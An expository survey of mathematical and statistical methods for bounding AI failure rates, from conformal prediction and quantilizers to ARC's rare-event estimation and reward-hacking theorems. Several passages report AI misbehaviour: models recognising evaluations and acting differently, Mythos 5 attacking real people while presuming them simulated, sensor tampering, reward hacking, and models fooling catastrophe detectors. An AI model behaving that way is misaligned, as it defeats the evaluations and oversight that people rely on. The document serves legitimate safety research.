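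The same problem arises when developers use one AI model to check another. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that if several layers of protection depend on the same language model, one fault in that model can make them all fail at once.

Testing is still useful for critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that proofs could demonstrate such reliability either, because a proof covers only a formal description of the system and its surroundings. Smith gave much the same reason.

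### Conformal prediction

The rule of three puts an upper bound on a system's failure rate without changing the system. Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to a system's predictions, large enough to keep their error rate at or below a stated level.

Suppose a self-driving car predicts how far it will travel before it stops. Engineers record 99 stops and note by how much the true distance exceeded the prediction each time. They sort these 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th, say 1.2 metres. From then on, the car adds 1.2 metres to its prediction. The next stopping distance will be within the new limit with probability at least 95 per cent, for the following reason:

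1. Together with the next stop, there are 100 stops.
2. If every order of the 100 stops is equally likely, the next stop's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. So the chance that it ranks among the 95 smallest is 95 in 100, and in that case it is no larger than the margin.

With n recorded cases and a permitted error rate α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

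The argument holds however the car makes its predictions, including with a neural network of any size. Even a bad predictor gets a valid margin, though a large one. The assumption in step 2 is called exchangeability, and it is weaker than independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, although each card affects what can come next. But 99 stops on dry roads and one on ice aren't exchangeable, and neither are stops over a period in which the brakes wear out.

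Even when the assumption holds, the 95 per cent is an average over all stops. If one stop in 20 is on ice and the car underestimates every one of them, the guarantee can still hold. Guaranteeing a very low error rate also takes as much data as before. With 99 recorded stops, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1 per cent, and the engineers would need 999,999 stops to guarantee one in a million.

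Researchers have begun to apply the method to language models. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Davidov and others that gives a lower limit on how many replies a model will produce before its first unsafe one.

### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the developer generates the random cases and so knows how they are drawn. To classify a picture x, the system makes many copies and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every colour value in each copy. It then classifies all the copies and returns the most common label.

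Suppose that the probability of this label for a noisy copy is at least p, where p is more than one half. Then the smoothed system gives the same label to every picture whose distance from x is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The distance is the ordinary straight-line kind: square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. R is called the certified radius, and the proof considers the worst classifier that fits the facts:

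1. Changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in some direction.
2. The change does most damage if the wrong labels all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, because the cloud then moves straight towards them.
3. Since a share p of the original cloud is on the near side, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from x.
4. Until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, more than half of the cloud stays on the near side and keeps the original label.

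The system has to estimate p by sampling, so the rule of three applies here too. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99997 with 95 per cent confidence, and R is about 4σ. A million copies would raise R only to about 4.5σ. The method needs a lot of computation, but it works for networks much too large for a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, because it only has to run the network. However, the guarantee covers the smoothed system, not the original network.

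The developer's choice of σ and distance measure determines which changes the guarantee covers. Suppose each colour value runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, so that R is about 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Within that radius, one value can go from its minimum to its maximum, or all of them can change by less than 1/255, the smallest step on an ordinary screen. A black sticker of ten by ten pixels on a white part of a stop sign changes 300 values by 1, which is a distance of about 17. For the guarantee to cover the sticker with 100,000 samples, σ would have to be more than 4, and that much noise would hide the sign.

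A certified radius of 1 covers only changes within a straight-line distance of 1 between pictures. Somebody chose that measure, and stickers and fog may matter more on a real road. More samples or a better theorem can increase the radius, but they can't show that straight-line distance was the right thing to measure.

### Waymo's miles

Outside randomised smoothing, testers rarely control which cases their system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of the system's use, and that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, handles this problem unusually well because its evidence comes from the streets where its cars operate.

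Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a gap far too large to be luck. If a type of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 90 million miles.

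On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

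The crash figures are consistent with the closure incident. Nobody was hurt, so the incident doesn't count as an injury crash and would leave the 82 per cent figure unchanged even if it happened every week. Construction closures are also a small part of all driving, and Waymo has carried passengers on California's freeways only since November 2025. Three cars in one closure are also not like three independent trials, because cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place.

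A made-up example shows how a change in conditions affects a bound. Suppose a car meets a closure once in 100,000 miles and mishandles one closure in 100. It then makes this mistake once in ten million miles. If roadworks become ten times as common, it makes the mistake once in a million miles, although nothing about the car has changed. More generally,

if no kind of case is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests.

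Testers can't learn k from the tests alone. If a kind of case could never have come up in the tests, no value of k is large enough. Researchers call this difference between the tested cases and the later ones a distribution shift.

The software changes too. Bryan Reimer, an MIT research scientist whom Sataua quotes, says this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made corrections, and started bringing the rides back in late July. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a correction may not work or may introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain high confidence in it except to run the system for a long time without a failure. Restarting the count from zero after every update would be too strict, since most of the software stays the same. But they knew of no convincing measure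 of how similar two programs are, so nobody can calculate how many of the old miles should still count.

### Language models and agents

Testers can easily collect independent samples from a language model by asking it the same question thousands of times. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, used such samples to bound the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. A budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only about a dozen replies from Microsoft's Phi-4. None were harmful, but the upper bound was still about 26 per cent. For Llama 3.2, a smaller model given a different prompt, the bound was about 4 to 5 per cent.

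A larger budget would lower these figures quickly, but the bound would still apply to only one prompt and one set of conditions. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues gave the same model the same prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. They saw no harmful replies at the lower temperature and four at the higher one. They also had to define "harmful", and in two experiments they counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals, including the acid in vinegar. This definition would miss a dangerous reply that named none of the three and include a harmless one that mentioned the acid. Other researchers try to estimate how likely rare failures are without sampling them, which requires further assumptions about the model.

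Agents are harder to test than single replies because they carry out long tasks and can retry. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that the usual assumption of independent, identical trials fails for agents, partly because the same instruction can lead to different plans. That reason is weak, since throws of a die also give different results and are still independent. Memory is a better reason, because an agent that keeps notes may do better on its tenth attempt than on its first. The paper is right that developers have to re-estimate failure rates whenever they replace the underlying model.

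Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out how much retrying matters, using a 2024 test in which researchers gave two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models a potentially dangerous task with four milestones. Each model attempted each milestone ten times, starting from a prepared state just before it, and failed all 40 attempts. A model with an 8.8 per cent chance of success at every milestone would still fail 40 times in a row 2.5 per cent of the time, so the results can't rule out a success rate that high at 97.5 per cent confidence.

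The guarantee that the test record supports depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If any failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to finish. The probability of such a run from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. There are 166 possible starting points in 169 attempts, so the probability of finishing is at most about 1 per cent. A more careful calculation by computer extends this limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the probability of finishing is 0.8 per cent after ten attempts and 1.2 per cent after 11, so the same 40 failures support a 1 per cent limit for only ten attempts.

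Both results assume that the agent never has a better chance in real use than it had from the prepared states, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test doesn't check this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its attempts, finds a route that skips a milestone, or benefits repeatedly from one piece of luck. For example, if a single guessable password gets the agent past all four milestones, and it has an 8.8 per cent chance of guessing that password, its chance of finishing is 8.8 per cent however few attempts it gets.

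### When the model recognises the test

A capable language model may be able to tell that it is being tested and may behave differently for that reason, whereas a road closure is the same to a car whether or not anyone is recording the result. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

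A clean record is weaker evidence if the model's failure rate may depend on whether it suspects a test. Let q be its failure rate when it doesn't suspect one. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of trials, only 120,000 of three million clean trials bear directly on q, and the upper bound on q is one in 40,000 instead of one in a million. If the model suspected nothing in ordinary use, a billion actions could include 25,000 failures instead of 1,000. Even the weaker bound assumes that the other 4 per cent of trials resemble ordinary use and that the model had no unstated suspicions. If it recognised every test, more tests of the same kind would give no bound on q.

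A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave the same way, and if q₁ and q₂ are equal, the original bound still holds. The evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is incomplete. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how large the effect was or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

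Bad behaviour is still evidence of a problem when a model recognises that it is being tested. During a security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning shows that it believes it is in a simulation.

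## Guarantees from assumptions about how a system learns or chooses

A model that recognises every test can pass any number of them, so some researchers look for limits on harm that don't depend on counting failures. They derive these limits mathematically from assumptions about how a system learns or chooses its actions.

### Quantilizers

A system that always picks the highest-scoring plan is vulnerable to errors in the score, so Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful person might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks these actions by score and chooses at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.1 it chooses from the top 10 per cent of what the person might do, and with q = 1 it imitates the person.

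Let c(a) be the cost of action a. The score may miss this cost completely, but the cost can't be negative. The guarantee takes two steps:

1. The quantilizer draws from a part of D with total probability q, so it takes any action at most 1/q times as often as D does.
2. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives: expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of D.

If the person would cause a catastrophe once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would cause one at most once in 1,000 choices. It reaches that limit if all the person's catastrophic actions are among the highest-scoring thousandth. Nobody has to specify what a catastrophe is, because the argument works for every cost function.

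The same inequality also limits how much good a quantilizer can do. The second column below is for a solution that a person would find once in a billion attempts.

| q | Chance of catastrophe, at most | Chance of finding the solution, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 0.000001 | No guarantee | 1 in 1,000 |

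Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better guarantee if all anyone knows is D's expected cost. *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a system takes some action more than 1/q times as often as D does, all of D's expected cost might come from that action, and the system would then exceed the limit. The usual penalty for chatbots, which Kwa and colleagues studied, allows such an increase when the action is rare enough.

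The guarantee depends on the claim that D's expected cost is low. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of "once in a million" takes about three million choices from D itself without a failure. If a neural network imitates the person, D includes the network's mistakes, and the person's good record doesn't show how rare those mistakes are.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a catastrophe takes five steps, and the person takes each one independently with probability 1 in 1,000, so the whole sequence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. A quantilizer that chooses each step with q = 0.01 could take each with probability 1 in 10, which raises the total to 10⁻⁵, ten billion times the person's probability. Choosing once among complete plans restores the limit of a 100-fold increase, but then the developer needs a trusted distribution over complete plans.

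*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the score omits benefits as well as harms. Suppose a doctor uses two treatments equally often. One saves a life and the other causes a death, but the score counts neither. The omitted effects cancel out on average, so the doctor's practice looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might always choose the harmful treatment. Carey proved that only imitation has any guarantee if the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad.

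Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and maximising the score made it fall over. Judged by the true goal, the quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theorem applied. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so the best 1 per cent provided fewer than four games to learn from.

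### A cautious choice among theories

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution over actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start instead from a set of theories about the world, assuming that one is right without knowing which. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging these probabilities may hide a high estimate from the right theory. Using the highest estimate from any theory is safe, but then one absurd theory could block every action. They therefore weigh each theory by how well it has predicted the data, and use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

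They assume that the true theory is in the set and has some prior probability p greater than zero, meaning its weight before any data arrive. Unlucky data can make the true theory look less likely, but

with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ × p.

The proof uses W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's current probability. For example, suppose a coin is fair, and an observer thinks "fair" and "always heads" are equally likely, so W starts at 2. Heads lowers the probability of "fair" to 1/3, so W rises to 3. Tails makes "fair" certain, so W falls to 1. The average of 3 and 1 is 2, so W doesn't rise on average, and the same is true for other theories and data. If W were the price of a share, nobody could expect to profit by buying it. But if W had more than a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, someone could expect a profit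 by buying at the start and selling at that point. So the probability that W ever reaches that value is at most δ.

The limit on harm is derived as follows. A theory is plausible if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the likelier theories. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays plausible, and so the highest risk estimate among the plausible theories is at least the true risk.

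With p at one in 1,000 and δ at one in 100, α has to be below one in 100,000, so a theory with a tiny share of the probability can block an action. Bengio and colleagues saw this effect in a game with ten slot machines, where a payout above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game. There were 1,024 equally likely settings, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee only if α is below about 0.001. The safeguard rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, and did about as well as averaging the theories when α was intermediate.

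Giving the true theory enough prior weight is much harder than giving it some. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down, a 100-bit theory has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and a true theory of the world would be far longer. If the true theory isn't in the set at all, every plausible theory might underestimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues list both excessive caution and the need for one complete, correct theory among their open problems.

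The data may also fail to show which theory is true. "Harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" predict the same readings for as long as the sensor works. If the sensor breaks, or an AI tampers with it, the readings are evidence for the wrong theory. With a small enough α, both theories remain plausible until then, so the safeguard could block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

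### Scientist AI

This method requires a system that estimates such probabilities honestly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a neural network, the Predictor, to do this as part of a design they call Scientist AI. They worry that a network trained to imitate people, or to win their approval, may acquire goals and choose its answers to further them.

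Their design therefore requires two things of training. The data must separate facts from what people have said. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company said so, but leaves open whether the product is safe. Training must also never reward the Predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, and even choosing between two versions of the Predictor by how well they did after release.

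The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

The Predictors that random initial settings could produce can be grouped by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the honest ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies any group's dangerous share. The proof is that after training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so the overall share is too.

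This is the quantilizer's inequality with C in place of 1/q. A quantilizer's factor follows from how it chooses, but a Predictor's developers have to show that C is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is, because training never rewards harmful consequences and so could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. They argue that R is small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. For example, if a harmful plan requires 20 false reassurances, and a Predictor gives each independently with probability 1 in 10, all 20 occur with probability 10⁻²⁰.

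However, a network that had acquired a goal could give all 20 false reassurances for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to produce a rare pattern of answers, which R already counts. The pattern is rare among all possible patterns, but networks don't produce all patterns equally often, and a simple goal inside a network could make this one much more common. Justifying the assumption that R is small therefore requires solving much of the original problem.

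The theorem also measures danger by the best estimate available from the data, so an honest Predictor will rate a hazard as safe if the data contain no evidence of it. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes that aren't coordinated, or interactions between several Predictors.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An AI system could also learn what is harmful by trial and error. Learning theorists judge such a system by its regret, which is how much more total reward it could expect from the best possible policy than from its own. They call it successful if its regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

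Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme aimed at deriving guarantees about AI agents from theorems of this kind. Irreversible mistakes are an obstacle to it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In the first, action *a* earns 1 every round, while taking action *b* even once leaves the agent with 0 forever. In the second, *a* and *b* are swapped. Suppose an agent doesn't know which world it is in and chooses *a* first with probability *r*. Over *n* rounds, its regret is about (1 − *r*) × *n* in the first world and *r* × *n* in the second, so in one of them it is at least *n*/2. Because the mistake is permanent, running for more rounds doesn't reduce the average regret per round.

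Most theorems avoid such traps by assuming that there are none, or that the world resets after each attempt. Neither assumption suits surgery or a spacecraft. Kosoy instead lets the agent hand a decision to an advisor, such as a person, and watch what the advisor does. Her theorem assumes that

- the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap;
- in every situation, the advisor takes the best long-term action with probability greater than ε;
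- the truth about the world and the advisor is one of N hypotheses that the agent starts with.

The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, giving likelier ones a higher chance, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action it checks whether, under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, the advisor would sometimes take that action. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent asks the advisor to act. Asking is informative because one of the remaining hypotheses gives the action a probability above ε and another gives it zero. Watching the advisor soon shows which is wrong, so the agent doesn't have to ask often.

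If T is roughly the number of rounds the agent plans for, its total regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) and its requests for help no faster than T^(1/4). When T becomes 10,000 times as large, the limit on regret per round falls to a tenth, and the limit on requests rises only tenfold. But both limits also depend heavily on N, the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, and ignoring an unspecified constant, the limit on regret guarantees nothing until T exceeds 10¹⁸. Kosoy expects other forms of the bound to be possible.

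This proof takes several pages, but showing that a human advisor meets its conditions would be much harder. A quantilizer tolerates a trusted person who is occasionally dangerous and multiplies the danger by at most 1/q. Kosoy's agent needs an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake, because it treats an action as safe if there is any chance the advisor would take it.

The third assumption is unrealistic in another way. The real world is more complicated than any agent inside it, so none of the agent's hypotheses is likely to be exactly true. Kosoy later developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel to deal with this. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Similarly, the engineers' assumption that the disturbance in the server room is at most 0.5 leaves open how likely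 each disturbance within that limit is.

The agent then chooses the policy whose worst-case expected result is best. Suppose it knows only that a machine breaks down between 1 and 10 per cent of the time. Running it earns 10 if it works and loses 100 if it breaks. The expected result is a gain of 8.9 at best and a loss of 1 at worst, so the agent leaves the machine off.

If the world fits one of the agent's sets and there are no traps, the agent can learn to do about as well as that set's worst case allows. It may still do worse than the best policy for the real world. A wider set is more likely to include the truth but guarantees less, as with the cautious models of the server room. If the world fits none of the sets, there is again no guarantee.

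### Estimating rare outputs from inside a network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is still looking for a way to calculate how often a network will violate a property when violations are too rare to find by sampling. Nobody has a good general method for this, even when the network, the inputs and the property are all fixed. With the theorems above, the difficulty is instead justifying their assumptions.

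ARC's approach starts from the presumption of independence, a rule proposed by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu in 2022, which treats quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how much effort structure can save with a detector that raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the alarm directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

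ARC calls this kind of estimate a heuristic argument. It isn't a proof, because a new observation can overturn it. For example, if x is true half the time and we presume that "x" and "not x" are independent, we estimate that "x and not x" is true a quarter of the time. The estimate drops to zero once someone notices that both parts depend on the same x. The experiment with 27 versions of one program shows how badly presuming independence can fail when nobody notices a common cause.

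Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and random inputs in eight styles, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find these probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each style, enough to produce the rarest tokens only about four times. Each method was then allowed only 65,536 runs of the model.

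Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the token more likely, draw those inputs more often, and then correct for the oversampling. For example, if a method makes an input 1,000 times as common, it counts each success on that input as a thousandth of a success. The third method, which doesn't search for such inputs, splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, assumes they are independent, and combines each sample of one part with each sample of the other. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The fourth assumes that the gap between the token's score and the highest score follows a bell curve.

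Both importance sampling methods did better than the splitting method, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was hardly better than guessing the same number for every token. But importance sampling has to find an input that causes the behaviour, which is sometimes practically impossible. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, even though that output's probability is easy to estimate as one in 2²⁵⁶. A model that behaves badly only when its input proves that it isn't being tested could pose the same problem.

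*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns zero. The splitting method tends to overestimate probabilities because uncorrelated parts need not be independent, as the example with Y = X² showed. The paper instead uses a series of thresholds and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each one to the next. For instance, nine steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give an estimate of one in a billion.

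Wu and Hilton's inputs consisted of independent tokens, and each output was a single token that a filter could easily block, whereas the harms that worry people usually take many steps.

### Trying to match sampling

After these experiments, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, the team turned to simpler networks and a more exact goal. With n random inputs, sampling has an expected squared error of

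(variance of the output) / n.

ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation of its structure, and that an algorithm given this explanation can answer questions about the network at least as well as sampling in about the same computing time. The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined but which roughly means that it deduces its answers from the network's structure. To rule out explanations that just contain the answer, the algorithm must do well on average over many randomly chosen questions.

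Such an algorithm depends heavily on its explanation. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm with only the crude argument estimates about 0.0001, because it has no structural reason to think that the other million or so inputs also give 1. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why. It hopes to find such explanations during training, using no more compute than the training does.

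In 2025 ARC had an algorithm that competed with sampling in experiments on networks with random weights, along with a sketch of a proof. The algorithm calculates each layer's averages, variances and more complicated correlations from those of the layer before. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for these networks. Trained networks are harder to handle because training creates structure that the explanation has to capture. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

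ARC plans eventually to train a model until its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe is acceptably low. A method that performs only as well as sampling wouldn't be enough, because sampling is impractical for estimating the probability of very rare events. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained ones, because trained networks have more structure that the method can use. The plan also needs a program that recognises catastrophes. ARC acknowledges that a model cleverer than this program could fool it, and a perfect estimate would then be the probability that the program raises an alarm, not the probability of a catastrophe.

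## Proofs that rule out a proposal

Kosoy showed in a few lines that no agent can be sure of learning well on its own if a single mistake can be permanent. She needed several pages and three assumptions to prove that an agent with an advisor can learn well.

Negative results are often easier because of their logical form. A guarantee is a claim that

in every world that fits the assumptions, the system has the property.

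To refute it, someone only has to show that

in some world that fits the assumptions, the system lacks the property.

Proving that a proposal fails requires neither a full world model nor a faithful specification. Nobody has to define sorting to see that an empty list is a bad answer to a request to sort [3, 1, 2]. People who disagree about what an aligned AI would do can still agree that it shouldn't build a machine to press its own off button, which is what one proposed design turned out to do.

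The failure must be one that the assumptions allow. Rivest's attack on Rabin's encryption scheme was outside Rabin's assumptions, so it broke the scheme without refuting the theorem. Ruling out a whole class of designs takes more than one example, because the proof must show that every design in the class can fail. It therefore starts from exact conditions that define the class, and it doesn't cover a design that violates any of them.

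### Ann and her alarm clock

An AI that learns what people want by watching them has to separate their wishes from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't do this from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and errors. Let π be the person's behaviour, meaning what they do in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if

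p(R) = π.

The observer is allowed to know π perfectly, so watching for longer wouldn't help.

Suppose Ann sets her alarm for six every evening and switches it off every morning without getting up. Most people would say that she wants to get up early but is weak-willed at six o'clock. Three other pairs explain the same behaviour:

- Ann is perfectly rational. Her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
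- Ann is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- Ann has no preferences. Her reward is always 0, and her planner produces this behaviour for any reward function.

The sensible explanation also has an exact opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. On this account, Ann wants to lie in, but her planning fails in exactly the way that makes her act like someone who wants to get up.

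When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Their proof that this doesn't help goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) that explains π can get π by applying p to R. This takes only a short extra program, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for some small number c.
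2. Anyone who has π can write out each of the three pairs in the list with another short program. For the rational Ann, the program gives a reward of 1 to each action in π and adds a planner that picks the highest reward. So K(listed pair) ≤ K(π) + c.
3. Putting these together, K(listed pair) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c for every pair that explains π, including the simplest one.
4. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two changes of sign, so the complexities of these two pairs differ by at most c.

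The three odd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, and an AI can't use simplicity to tell a person's reward from its exact opposite. If the AI gives R and −R equal weight, the expected reward of every action is ½R − ½R = 0, so the AI has no reason to prefer any action.

The proof assumes a programming language in which short programs can carry out these steps. Somebody could invent a language in which "0" stands for the sensible explanation of Ann, but they would already have to know that explanation.

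Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the odd ones, so an AI that favors simple explanations would reject it. A sensible explanation has to include the size of every bias, for example, and biases are irregular. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this argument.

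Later work no longer avoids assumptions about how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way across several tasks and is close to optimal. The first assumption isn't enough by itself, because someone who minimises −R behaves exactly like someone who maximises R in every task. The second assumption rules out the minimiser, and the resulting algorithm "does not obviously fail due to an impossibility result". But the perfectly rational Ann, who wants both to set her alarm and to switch it off, is also optimal, so excluding her takes a further restriction, such as a limit on what rewards can depend on.

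Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions. An AI could use the same ones. But observing behaviour cannot show that the assumptions are right, because the explanations they exclude predict the same behaviour. Somebody therefore has to choose the assumptions as part of the specification.

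### When a proxy reward can be hacked

Suppose a true reward function does exist and a developer trains an AI on a proxy for it. The average loss depends on the proxy's errors. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied the stricter question of whether increasing the proxy reward could ever decrease the true reward.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let J₁ be a policy's expected total reward by the true measure and J₂ its expected total by the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

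J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it. A plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the counted rooms and can leave out at most the kitchen in exchange, so the plan is never worse overall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

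If the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean, even the proxy that counts two rooms becomes hackable. For example, the robot might start by cleaning each room with probability 0.5, then raise the probability to 0.6 for the attic and lower it to 0.3 for the kitchen. The proxy score would go up by 0.1, but the true reward would go down by 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens with almost every proxy. Their theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. The rewards must depend on the current step and not on the history. Then

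if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it.

A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from its own. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order.

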